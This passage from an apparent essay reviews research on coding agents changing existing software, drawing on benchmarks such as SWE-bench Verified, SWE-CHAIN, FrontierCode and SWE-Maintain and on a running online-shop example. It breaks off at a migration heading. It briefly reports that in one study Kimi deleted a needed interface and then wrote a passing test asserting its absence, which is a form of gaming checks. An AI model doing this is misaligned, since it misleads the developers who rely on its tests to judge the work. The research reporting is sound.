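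Copying the nearest code will often preserve what other programs expect, but it can also reproduce accidental behaviour along with required behaviour, and it may miss a convention followed in a neighbouring part of the system. An agent that obeys a written rule this reliably might also change an ID format that a partner company depends on. Zhu and colleagues could not observe that kind of damage because their tests accepted both versions. Every written rule they tried also stated its own priority, so the results don't show how agents treat a rule that doesn't.

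### Recording behaviour before changing it

Human engineers ask the system's owners why it works as it does and read its logs to see how people and other programs use it. Before changing the code, they can also write characterization tests, which record what it does now, right or wrong. In Feathers's procedure, the programmer writes a test that calls a function and expects a dummy result. The test fails, and the error message shows the actual result, which the programmer pastes into the test as the expected result. The hardest part is separating the code from its dependencies so that a test can run it.

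Suppose the ten-year-old shop pays a partner website 2.5% commission on every order that comes through it. The partner also calculates these commissions for its monthly invoice, and the shop's finance department pays only if the totals match to the cent. A developer wants to tidy up the function that calculates commission. The function is described only as returning 2.5% of the order total in whole cents.

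For an order of €18.30, the exact commission is 45.75 cents. Test x shows that the function returns 45, so it rounds down, whereas ordinary rounding would give 46. For a refund of the same order, the function rounds −45.75 down to −46. The shop therefore pays 45 cents on the sale and takes back 46 on the return.

That looks like a bug, but the tests can't show whether it is one. Old invoices might show that the partner also deducts 46 cents, and someone in finance might know that the contract requires rounding everything down. "Correcting" the function would then make the next invoice fail to match. With 10,000 orders a month and evenly spread totals, using ordinary rounding for sales would raise about half the commissions by a cent and change the monthly total by around €50. Feathers advises leaving such a test in place until someone establishes that the behaviour is wrong.

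Agents can do much of this. Writing a characterization test means running code, reading an error and editing a file, which agents already do in a loop. An agent with access to the invoices could also compare ten years of them with the function's results. Once tests record a behaviour, agents mostly preserve it. In the study by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.6-sol in Codex kept all the existing regression tests passing in 91% of the repositories that had them.

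The team should save the original tests and run them against the new code. In the shop, a test written after the change would wrongly record −45 as the correct refund. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) found that models tend to write a mostly new set of tests when code changes, with only 29.3% of the tests matching on average. Even when an edit left the program's behaviour the same, models discarded about 11 tests per evaluation and wrote about 12 new ones.

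Some old tests do need to change. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an agent must distinguish an obsolete test from a valid one that has exposed a regression. If the shop and its partner agree on a new rounding rule, the test expecting −46 will fail because it is obsolete, but the agent can know this only if somebody tells it about the agreement.

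Asking the owners is harder to hand over to an agent. Some teams in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* set up their agents to pause when they lack necessary knowledge, so that a developer can find the person who has it. A harness could also let the agent message that person. Both arrangements work only if the agent detects that it lacks the knowledge, and *PRAXIS* found that its agent had no cue to investigate further. In test x, the mismatch between 45 and −46 provides a cue and gives an agent or a developer a specific question to ask finance.

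## Changing one thing without breaking the rest

Researchers can score an agent's change to existing code with tests much like the ones that recorded the shop's commission rules. They take a change that a project's developers once made and run the project's tests on the code before and after it. Fail-to-pass tests, which fail before the change and pass after it, check that the requested change works. Pass-to-pass tests, which pass both times, check that nothing else broke. The agent gets the old code and a description of the problem, and the researchers run both sets of tests on the code it submits.

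Write F for the fail-to-pass tests, P for the pass-to-pass tests and c for the code after the agent's change. Then:

resolved(c) = 1 if every test in F ∪ P passes on c, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the ten-year-old shop now accepts discount codes, and customers complain that the checkout rejects SPRING25 when they type it as "spring 25". Whatever they type goes through a small function that trims spaces from both ends. The agent changes this function so that it removes every space and capitalises every letter.

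| Test | Set | Before | After the agent's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "spring 25" earns the discount | F | fails | passes |
| "Spring25" earns the discount | F | fails | passes |
| "SPRING25" earns the discount | P | passes | passes |
| The checkout refuses an expired code | P | passes | passes |
| The gift note "Happy birthday, Ann" prints as typed | P | passes | fails |

The gift-note box uses the same function, so Ann's card now reads "HAPPYBIRTHDAY,ANN". The agent fully fixed the reported bug but still scores 0. If it had made the correction inside the discount lookup instead, all five tests would pass. If nobody had written the fifth test, the same patch would score 1, and the shop would learn from customers that gift notes were broken.

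### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

For about two years the standard test of this kind was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. Scores rose quickly. In a simple harness that offers little more than a command line, the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 21.6% of the issues. In 2025, o3 resolved 58.4%, GPT-5 65% and GPT-5.2 72.8%.

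OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure leading models on 23 February 2026 (Baker 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*). According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI said it did so because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Exposure in training raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so it is hard to tell whether a given score is too high or too low, or by how much.

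The harness also affected the results. Eleven days before OpenAI's statement, Epoch AI upgraded the tools and environments it used for the benchmark and changed its token limits. When it reran key models, their scores improved significantly.

### From one issue to a whole release

Most issues in SWE-bench Verified need only a small fix. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the developers' own fixes for a sample of these issues changed about 17 lines on average. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gives agents 48 much larger tasks. Each starts from one released version of a Python project, and the agent has to produce the next version from its release notes and the discussions they link to. The developers' own changes averaged 611 lines across 21 files. The agent must pass all of a task's tests, on average 81 fail-to-pass and 793 pass-to-pass.

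GPT-5 resolved 21% of these tasks in the better of two harnesses, compared with 65% on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 resolved 23%, compared with 73% on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.4, from early 2026 and the newest OpenAI model in the published results, resolved 25%.

The drop from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-EVO is mostly evidence about task size. All-or-nothing marking lowers scores more when a task combines several changes, as it did for large new programs. An agent that gets each change right 65% of the time would get four independent changes all right in only 18% of attempts, so releases don't have to be difficult in some special way to produce a drop this large. The tasks that no agent resolved combined about 15 pull requests on average, while the easiest group averaged fewer than two.

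One thing does look different from the new builds, where failed programs often missed only a handful of tests. Le and colleagues also calculated a score with partial credit, called the Fix Rate. For a single task it is:

Fix Rate = (tests in F that pass) ÷ (all tests in F), or 0 if any test in P fails

The gift-note patch would still get zero, while a patch that accepted "Spring25" but not "spring 25" and left everything else alone would get one half. GPT-5.4's average Fix Rate was 34%, nine points above its share of resolved tasks, so it averaged only 12% on the tasks it didn't resolve. The score doesn't show whether its patches made few of the requested changes work or broke something that had worked before.

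The SWE-EVO results are also less certain than the headline score suggests. Le and colleagues name GPT-5.4's 25% as the best result, but their table lists GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, at 39.6% (19 tasks) in one harness and 4.2% (two tasks) in the other. They suggest that the GLM models are sensitive to the harness. They also report that no combination of model and harness solved about 64% of the tasks. That would leave only about 17 solved tasks, fewer than GLM-4.7 solved in its better run, so either the count omits that run or one of the figures is wrong. The small number of tasks also makes GPT-5.4's score imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 39%.

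### Release upgrades and regressions

A pass-or-fail score for a whole release doesn't show how much an agent broke. *SWE-CHAIN* (2026) measures breakage separately, using 155 release upgrades from nine Python packages. The upgrades form 12 sequences, in which the agent builds each upgrade on its own code from the previous one. The paper counts the upgrade tests that the agent's code passes (a), the upgrade tests that it fails (b), and other tests that passed before the upgrade and now fail (r).

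resolving = a ÷ (a + b)

precision = a ÷ (a + r)

Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code did best in the runs of April and May 2026, scoring 60.8% on resolving and 80.6% on precision. GPT-5.5 in Codex was close behind at 57.5% and 80.1%. Nine combinations of model and harness averaged 44.8% on resolving and 65.4% on precision. At 80.6% precision, an agent breaks about 24 old tests for every 100 upgrade tests it passes.

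Those figures were measured after the agent had one chance to repair crashes, such as a file that no longer imports. Before the repair, Opus 4.7's precision was 67.4%, or about 48 broken tests per 100 passed, while its resolving score was only 2.5 points lower than after it. Roughly half of the broken tests therefore came from faults the agent could fix once it saw an error message. In ordinary development, continuous integration would provide that message.

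The wording of the task affected precision far more. On one sequence of 12 upgrades to pytest, a popular testing tool, the researchers kept the upgrades the same and varied how much the specification contained:

| What the agent received | Opus 4.7: resolving | Opus 4.7: precision | GPT-5.5: resolving | GPT-5.5: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release notes with linked discussions | 44.5% | 8.9% | 47.4% | 9.9% |
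| Problem statements only | 62.6% | 7.8% | 44.5% | 9.5% |
| Problem statements with general expectations and constraints | 66.1% | 88.1% | 53.4% | 92.1% |
| The same, with exact details of interfaces and behaviour | 66.7% | 89.2% | 68.1% | 93.3% |
| The same, with acceptance criteria | 73.9% | 93.5% | 67.8% | 89.7% |

Without the expectations and constraints, both agents broke about ten old tests for every upgrade test they passed. When these were included, the agents broke about one old test for every seven to twelve upgrade tests passed. Opus 4.7 completed nearly as much of the upgrade either way, so the extra text mainly helped it avoid changing what it should have left alone. This is the best evidence in these studies that missing information about existing behaviour, as well as weak programming, causes regressions. It comes from a single package, though, and one fatal error can make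 hundreds of tests fail at once, so a few bad upgrades may account for much of the gap. *SWE-CHAIN* used the middle level of specification for its main results. A language model wrote those specifications after reading the developers' code changes, which a maintainer planning an upgrade would not have.

### What passing tests leaves out

Tests check only the behaviour somebody chose to test. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a patch can pass them and still be badly made or insecure. In the discount example, an agent could pass all five tests with code that pastes whatever the customer types straight into a database command, which would let an attacker run their own commands. It could add a second price calculation alongside the shop's existing one, and the next developer to change a price rule would probably update only one of them. Or it could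 fix the bug in three lines but also reformat forty unrelated files, so the reviewer would have to search through all the changes to find the fix.

Human reviewers normally catch such things. In March 2026 METR measured how often they would reject patches that SWE-bench Verified counts as correct. Four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's projects, reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, released in 2025. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them to check whether the tests were rejecting good patches.

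Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their own past decisions, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

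Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Maintainers found that others didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code. Style problems are usually easy to fix, but the pass-to-pass tests are supposed to catch code that a patch breaks, and they missed these bugs. The mix of problems varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

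The study put the agents at a disadvantage by giving each a single attempt without the reviewer's comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch and resubmit it. METR says it isn't claiming a basic limit on what agents can do, and that better prompting would probably remove many of the problems. The study also favoured the agents in one way, because the maintainers ignored missing tests. The maintainers couldn't run automated checks, and some may have recognised the old human patches.

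METR's 31 failed patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one of those issues. OpenAI's audit found many such errors. METR's check was small and covered only three of the 12 projects, so it doesn't refute the audit, but it suggests that wrongful rejections were more common in some parts of the benchmark than in others.

### Scoring for a merge

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark to automate a maintainer's judgement of a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the method, which has changed little since the first version in June. Open-source maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing down what a mergeable patch to their own project must do. Ordinary tests check the behaviour, and other checks limit which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may change.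 The grader also runs the agent's new tests on the original code, where they must fail, because a test that passes on unfixed code hasn't detected the problem. A language model uses written criteria to assess readability and fit with the project's design.

Maintainers mark some criteria as blockers, meaning that they would reject a patch that fails them. A patch that misses a blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted share of the remaining points. In one task, the agent had to write a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, but if a developer later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had made this fault a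 blocker, which is defensible because it would cause trouble later, although in a real review it would take one comment and a minute's work to fix.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) is harder than version 1.1, with maintainers' solutions that change 67% more files and 89% more lines. The instructions are deliberately informal, and new criteria test for thoroughness. If the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, the agent should find and fix both. The checking process also revealed a security hole in code that one project's human developers had merged, so a maintainer's acceptance doesn't prove that code is safe.

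Claude Opus 5.5 led the first results with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Because blocked patches score zero and no patch can score more than 100%, at least 49.1% of its patches, and probably more, cleared every blocker. That doesn't mean maintainers would merge 49.1% of them. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed each patch, but this benchmark applies rules that maintainers wrote in advance, and a language model decides whether patches meet some of those rules.

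Cognition also trains its own coding model, SWE-2, so it has an interest in the results. There is no sign that it tilted the new version in its own favour. SWE-2's score fell from 50.0% on version 1.1 to 23.9% on version 2.0, much more steeply than the scores of the two leading models.

### Why these scores can't be subtracted from scores on new builds

In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 88% of the small new programs in Zero2Repo and scored 42.8% on FrontierCode 2.0. The roughly 45-point difference isn't necessarily the effect of working with existing code.

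But almost everything else differs between the two tests. Zero2Repo's judge only runs hidden tests, so a new program could be unreadable and still count as solved. A program like that would get a lower score, or zero, on FrontierCode. Zero2Repo's specifications are unusually complete, while FrontierCode leaves requirements out on purpose. On the pytest upgrades, that kind of difference in wording changed precision by about 80 points. The programming languages, job sizes and harnesses differ too.

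A different choice of tests reverses the comparison and makes changing existing code look far easier than building. GPT-5.6-terra fully matched the original on only 8.8% of the 522 packages it rebuilt from scratch. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same generation of models, scored 47.5% on FrontierCode 1.1, which tests changes to existing code.

A model's scores can differ widely even between two versions of one benchmark. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) lists SWE-2 at 92.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and at 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 89.9% and 57.9% on the same two versions, which puts it slightly behind SWE-2 on the older one and at about twice SWE-2's score on the newer one. The gap between a model's scores on two tests depends heavily on how hard the designers made each test, and it varies from model to model.

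A fair comparison would change only whether there is existing code. Researchers could write one specification for a feature that a project added in a recent release. Some agents would build the feature as a separate library in an empty folder, and others would add it to the project. Both groups would use the same model, harness, time limit and number of attempts, and be scored on the same tests of the feature. Any difference in scores would measure how much harder it is to work inside existing code. The project's pass-to-pass tests would separately measure how often the second group broke something else. The feature would have to be too recent to appear in the model's training data. A weakness of this design is that it works only for fairly self-contained features, which are probably the easiest to add to a project.

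Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The study of 20 programming projects mentioned earlier comes closest in subject, but it didn't set the same project both with and without existing code. The pytest experiment used the most similar method, holding the upgrades fixed and varying only the specification, but every agent in it worked on existing code. It is therefore still unknown whether agents are worse at changing code than at writing it when the jobs are equal in size and the instructions equally clear.

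Even a well-matched comparison would leave out the conditions of a live system. All these benchmarks run on copies of a project, with no customers and no stored records that matter. METR's maintainers also reviewed patches in private copies of their projects. In the discount example, a careful agent might make the lookup ignore capital letters, leave the gift notes alone and pass all five tests. But if the shop has been sending out personal codes for a year, its database may hold both "Anna10" and "ANNA10", issued to two different people. None of the five tests would catch this clash, because it exists only in the shop's real data.

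## How errors build up over a series of changes

A live product keeps changing. The ten-year-old shop might add discount codes in March, make them ignore spaces in April and adopt its partner's new rounding rule in May. Each change starts from the code and data that the last one left. Most of the benchmarks described so far don't test this, because they give the agent a clean copy of code that the project's own developers wrote.

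Suppose each change has a 1% chance of causing a regression that nobody notices, and that the changes are independent of one another. Then over 100 changes:

chance of at least one regression = 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If each change independently has a 1% risk of causing a problem, the chance of at least one problem is about 10% after 10 changes and about 95% after 300. Even this small risk makes a problem almost certain over time for a product that changes several times a week.

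Real changes aren't independent, though, and regressions may cluster. Suppose 90 systems out of 100 have tests that catch every regression, while each change to the other ten has a 10% chance of causing one that the tests miss. The average risk is still 1%, but after 100 changes to each system, only about 10% of the systems have had any regressions, and those have had about ten each. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same from the first change to the hundredth. In practice, a fault may mislead whoever makes the next change, which raises the risk as the series goes on, or somebody may find and repair it, which prevents further harm.

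When a change meets an immediate need but creates extra work later, programmers call that extra work technical debt. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in 1992. A team borrows when it ships its first attempt at some code, and repays the loan by rewriting the code once it understands the problem better.

### Three changes in a row

Agents score worse when changes come in a sequence. According to *Agentic Software* (2026), leading models scored over 80% on isolated tasks but at most 38% on EvoClaw, a benchmark of continuous development. The drop doesn't show what went wrong, because the later tasks in a sequence may be harder.

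Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, found a way to separate the two explanations. Their October 2026 benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 episodes from 50 Python repositories. Each episode has three tasks, which are real changes from a project's history in their original order. The agent does the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' code for the earlier tasks and once from its own. The task, the model and the hidden tests stay the same, and every task begins in a fresh session, so only the starting code differs.

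The researchers ran five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This gave 1,996 pairs of runs. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). The gap grew from 4.0 points at the second step to 7.2 at the third. When all the earlier tests also had to pass, the gap was 14.0 points. No combination of system and model completed all three steps cleanly in more than 24% of episodes.

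Pan and colleagues then split the pairs by the condition of the code that the agent had left itself:

| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any condition | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

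Two-thirds of the agents' own starting points already failed earlier tests, and agents almost never fixed those failures. Where the earlier tests passed, agents did about as well starting from their own code as from the developers'. Pan and colleagues therefore attribute agents' worse results on their own code mainly to failures carried forward, rather than to code debt. Code debt is their term for code that works but is harder to build on, such as the second price calculation that an agent might add to the shop.

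In one example, an agent's mistake in one task made it fail the next. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to add a function to a library that reads lists of changes between files. The function had to accept the list as a string. The agent lost the line endings when it split the string into lines, so the hidden tests failed. The next task was to make another part of the library accept strings. The agent succeeded when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own, it reused its line-splitting code and failed again.

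However, most of these inherited failures are probably not regressions. At the second step, an inherited failure means only that the agent's first change failed its tests, and agents solved an average of 43% of the first tasks. In 28% of the inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change. In a real shop, whoever had asked for the discount codes would soon complain that they didn't work. The scoring also creates part of the 14-point gap, because an agent that starts from faulty code can succeed only by repairing a fault that nobody has mentioned, without seeing the tests that detect it.

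Pan and colleagues say that their finding about clean code rules out a disadvantage of more than half a point, but this refers to passing all the tests together. On the new task alone, after they removed tasks that the earlier changes had already solved, the difference was −1.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6, so a modest disadvantage is still possible. The clean cases were also the ones in which the agent had done well so far, so they can't show what would happen if somebody repaired the faulty ones.

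The repositories in the study were small, with a median of 1,744 lines of Python, and the developers' own changes had a median of 17 lines. Neither model was among the strongest available in October 2026. Stronger models would presumably leave fewer failures, but nobody has shown whether they would also be better at repairing failures left by earlier changes.

### Longer series

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) followed agents over many more rounds. The benchmark has 100 tasks from 68 Python repositories. In each task, the agents must bring an old version of a project up to a later one, which the developers reached after an average of 233 days and 71 recorded changes. One agent, the architect, reads the list of failing tests and writes up to five requirements. A second, the programmer, carries them out. An outside program then runs the tests, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

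The researchers tested 20 models from eight companies and counted the tasks in which a model never broke anything that had worked. Most models managed this in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Only two, both from Anthropic's Claude Opus series, managed it in more than half. If the rounds were independent, a model that broke nothing in a quarter of its 20-round tasks would have about a 7% chance of breaking something in each round. In practice, regressions became more frequent as the rounds went on for 12 of the 20 models, although for 11 models each regression tended to affect fewer tests.

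These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because both agents were instructed not to run any tests, though the programmer could read them.

Agents in these studies begin with a design that people made, whereas those in *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) start from an empty folder and must build on their own earlier decisions. The benchmark, first published in March 2026 and later revised, has 36 problems with 196 steps in total. One problem begins with a program that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later steps add support for JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic corrections and finally three more languages. An agent that wrote its first version for Python alone has to rework it repeatedly. Each step describes only the program's external behavior, and the agent can't see the tests.

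None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test, old and new, at 14.8% of the steps. It passed the new step's tests at 28.1% of the steps, but at nearly half of those it failed at least one earlier requirement. Newer models have improved little on this measure. In the November 2026 results on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page, GPT-6 Astra reached 16.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 14.3%. Part of the reason is the marking, since one missed edge case at the second step can make every later step fail.

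Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. Their measure of erosion shows how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. They count the independent paths through each function and calculate:

mass of a function = paths × √(lines of code)

erosion = (mass of functions with more than 10 paths) ÷ (mass of all functions)

A function with 20 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 200. If the rest of the program is ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each, their masses also add up to 200, so erosion is 0.5. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding cases to a program's main function, which grew from 38 lines and 13 paths to 240 lines and 92 paths. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or long-winded, rose in 75.5% of runs.

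### Messy code or failures left in place

Orlanski and colleagues' data give little evidence that the growing mess is connected to the falling scores. The correlation between erosion at one step and the share of tests passed at the next was practically zero (−0.018). Erosion slightly predicted the cost of the next step (0.167), but program length predicted it much better (0.502). Pan and colleagues also found no link between the size or complexity of the agent's earlier change and failure on the next task.

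The best evidence against them comes from *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, June 2026). The researchers took tasks from four existing benchmarks and deleted the bodies of some of the functions involved. An agent rewrote those functions from descriptions, and the researchers kept only the versions that passed all the project's existing tests and did not already solve the original task. An agent then attempted that task twice, once on the human code and once on the rewritten code. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5.

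Agents did worse on the rewritten code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark. Results for GPT-5 were mixed, with small gains on two benchmarks and a 12.5-point drop on a third, where only 16 tasks were comparable. Across all runs, the success rate fell from about 53% to 48%. This drop is close to Pan and colleagues' overall figure, but in this study the starting code always passed its tests.

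Patel and colleagues found that standard measures of code complexity and length failed to predict whether the agent's or the human's version would be harder to build on. Changes to how a function checks its input or handles errors were a better predictor. For example, an agent might return an empty value where the original code raised an error, and the existing tests would still pass. Among tasks where only one of the two versions worked, such a change nearly doubled the odds that it was the human one.

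This narrows the disagreement considerably. A changed error rule is a fault in behaviour, like the lost line endings, but the code passed because no test checked for it. Such faults can't be the whole explanation, though. A language model examined 262 cases in which only the human version worked and the agent had changed something beyond style. It traced the failing test to the agent's earlier change in just 21% of them. The other cases are mostly unexplained.

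Differences in design may account for some of the remaining gap. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, the second task involved functions the agent had just rewritten, whereas 55 of the 200 later tasks in SWE-Maintain were functionally unrelated to the earlier ones. The human code also came from well-known public projects, and a model that had seen it in training might extend it more easily. Pan and colleagues' comparison could have the same bias, but their repositories were mostly small and probably less familiar.

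In one case from Pan and colleagues, an agent's code passed its tests but caused failures later. The agent had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3. The developers had defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent fixed only the places that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. At the third step, other code in the file needed the missing names, and eight of ten tests failed with the agent's version. The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because the developers wrote that other code with their own fix in place. But a team could easily have the same problem if someone's change relied on an agent's partial fix.

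### Tidying up or running the old tests

If messy code is the main problem, agents should write cleaner code or stop regularly to tidy it. Orlanski and colleagues tried the first approach with a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. With most models and prompts, the code started cleaner but then deteriorated about as fast as it did without such prompts.

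Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin (2026), in *Everything but the Software*, tested the effect of regular clean-up. In 315 runs, three models each built a small Python package by adding ten features, and some runs included a clean-up session after every feature. The clean-up removed the most complex functions, but it raised the share of hidden tests passed by only 1.2 points compared with giving the agent longer sessions. It also cost about twice as much as building the features alone. When the agents then received an unexpected new request, Gemini completed it in 8 of 21 runs with clean-up sessions and in 16 of 21 where a reviewing agent had only read the code and commented.

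Cleaning up code can itself cause regressions. *RepoClean* (2026) asked seven models to remove obsolete code, and all seven broke tests that had been passing. In one case, Kimi deleted an interface that the program still needed, then wrote and passed a test checking that the interface was gone.

If the main problem is that failures are left in place, the remedy is to run every earlier test after each change and reject any change that breaks one. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, although on small functions and with older models such as GPT-4o. The models revised each of 542 functions over eight turns, and between 40% and 73% of the functions, depending on the model, lost behaviour that had been correct. The researchers then ran the earlier tests after every turn and, if one failed, restored the last good version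 and let the model try once more. With this check, DeepSeek-V3's score at the final turn rose from 75.8% to 87.9%. None of the other remedies they tried helped every model.

Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin's results fit this explanation. Only one of their 315 runs ended with an unrepaired regression. In their setup, agents couldn't alter tests that the project had already accepted, and a faulty change could be undone. The two researchers think these rules probably helped, but they ran no version without them, and they used only one small package, which is an easy test. By contrast, agents in SWE-Maintain and SlopCodeBench never saw the tests that exposed their accumulated failures, and agents in SWE-CI weren't allowed to run them.

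For the shop, this means saving the test for the gift notes and running it after every later change, even those that seem unrelated. It also means writing tests for bad input, where Patel and colleagues' results suggest that agents' code often departs from the original. Even then, some faults that no test covers will appear only months later.

### Whether human teams do the same

Evidence is mixed on whether systems maintained by human teams decline as Lehman's laws predict. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin cite a study of more than fifteen years of changes to one system, which found only partial support for decay, and a review of many systems, which found similarly mixed results.

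Orlanski and colleagues applied their measures to 473 public Python repositories. Erosion averaged 0.34, compared with 0.68 for the agents' programs, and verbosity averaged 0.19, compared with 0.44. Among repositories with enough history to compare, erosion rose in 53% and verbosity in 68%. People's code gets worse too, but less often and more slowly. The agents' disadvantage may be shrinking. On Snorkel AI's page, GPT-6 Astra's best run had a verbosity of 0.16, slightly below the human average, though its erosion was still higher, at 0.56.

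The comparison of speeds is rough, because each step in SlopCodeBench adds a whole feature to a young program, while the human figures come from up to 30 changes sampled across a project's life. The human figures also describe the code's structure, not how often people broke something. SWE-Maintain doesn't show how often people break things either, because the researchers discarded every sequence in which a developer broke an earlier test, unless a later change had deliberately made that test obsolete. No study here gave human programmers the same series of tasks as the agents.

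Messy code may also hinder people more than agents. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin mention a study of 39 codebases in which resolving an issue took 124% longer in low-quality files, though the study has ties to a company that sells code-analysis tools. Patel and colleagues considered having human developers build on agents' code but judged it impractical at the scale of their study. A team whose engineers still expect to read and repair the code therefore has a reason to keep it tidy, even if the next agent could work with messy code.

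## Preparing a change that can be undone

Some faults will reach users no matter how many tests a team saves. *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) describes how Google's reliability engineers assume that any new release may contain a bug. They therefore prepare a way to reverse each risky change, and they do most of this work before any user sees the new version.

Suppose the shop's table of order lines has a column called `price`, which holds each line's price before any discount code. The refund program used this column when it paid back €20 for a mug the customer had bought for €15. The team wants to rename the column `list_price` so that nobody makes that mistake again.

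The team should first write down what the change is for and the worst it could do. Here the benefit is only a clearer name. At worst, customers couldn't check out, or the shop would lose ten years of prices. Google's *Launch Coordination Checklist*, from about 2005, includes questions such as what happens when a machine dies. An agent can draft answers to a list like this, but someone with authority over the shop should decide whether a clearer name is worth the risk. In *Large-Scale Changes*, Hyrum Wright writes that the Google engineers who approve very large code changes occasionally decide that a clean-up isn't worth doing.

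Next, the team finds out who depends on the column. Google's indexing tool Kythe maps the links between parts of the codebase, so an engineer can find the code that calls a given function. Agents can run such searches too. *A Hybrid Dependency-Aware Framework for Task Decomposition and Dynamic Agent Generation* (2026) traces the dependencies inside a database mostly with a parser, which follows fixed grammar rules, and uses a language model only for code the parser can't handle. Neither Kythe nor this framework would find a spreadsheet in the finance department that reads the column every month. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* also includes a check for partners who depend on the service and need to know about the launch. Someone has to ask those partners, and only the other teams can agree to change their own programs.

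The team then splits the work into small steps. Wright points out that engineers can easily find the cause of a test failure in a change to 25 files, but not in a change to 10,000. A Google tool called Rosie divides a large edit into pieces that engineers can test, review and submit separately. Dividing an edit this way is largely mechanical, and Google automated much of it without coding agents. It is harder to choose steps that leave every program working, including those that haven't been updated yet.

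### Why a one-line rename stops the shop

In the shop that hasn't opened, an agent can rename the column with one command:

`ALTER TABLE order_lines RENAME COLUMN price TO list_price;`

It then changes the code to match and restarts the program.

The trading shop has 20 servers. When the command renames `price` to `list_price`, the code on all of them still reads `price`, so every checkout fails. Updating the servers first doesn't help, because the new code reads `list_price`, which doesn't exist yet. If the team runs the command and then updates one server every three minutes, the last server is broken for an hour, and about half of the checkout attempts in that hour fail. Changing the name back halfway through would break the servers already updated. The finance, warehouse and refund programs also fail until their owners change them.

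Strong Migrations, a tool that checks database changes in web applications, warns that renaming a column in use "will cause errors in your application". An online shop could avoid these errors by closing while its team updates everything at once. *Expand/Contract* (Hodgson, 2023) recommends considering this whenever a team has the option. But a long data conversion would keep the shop closed for a long time, and the team can't control when customers update a phone app.

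### Renaming the column in seven steps

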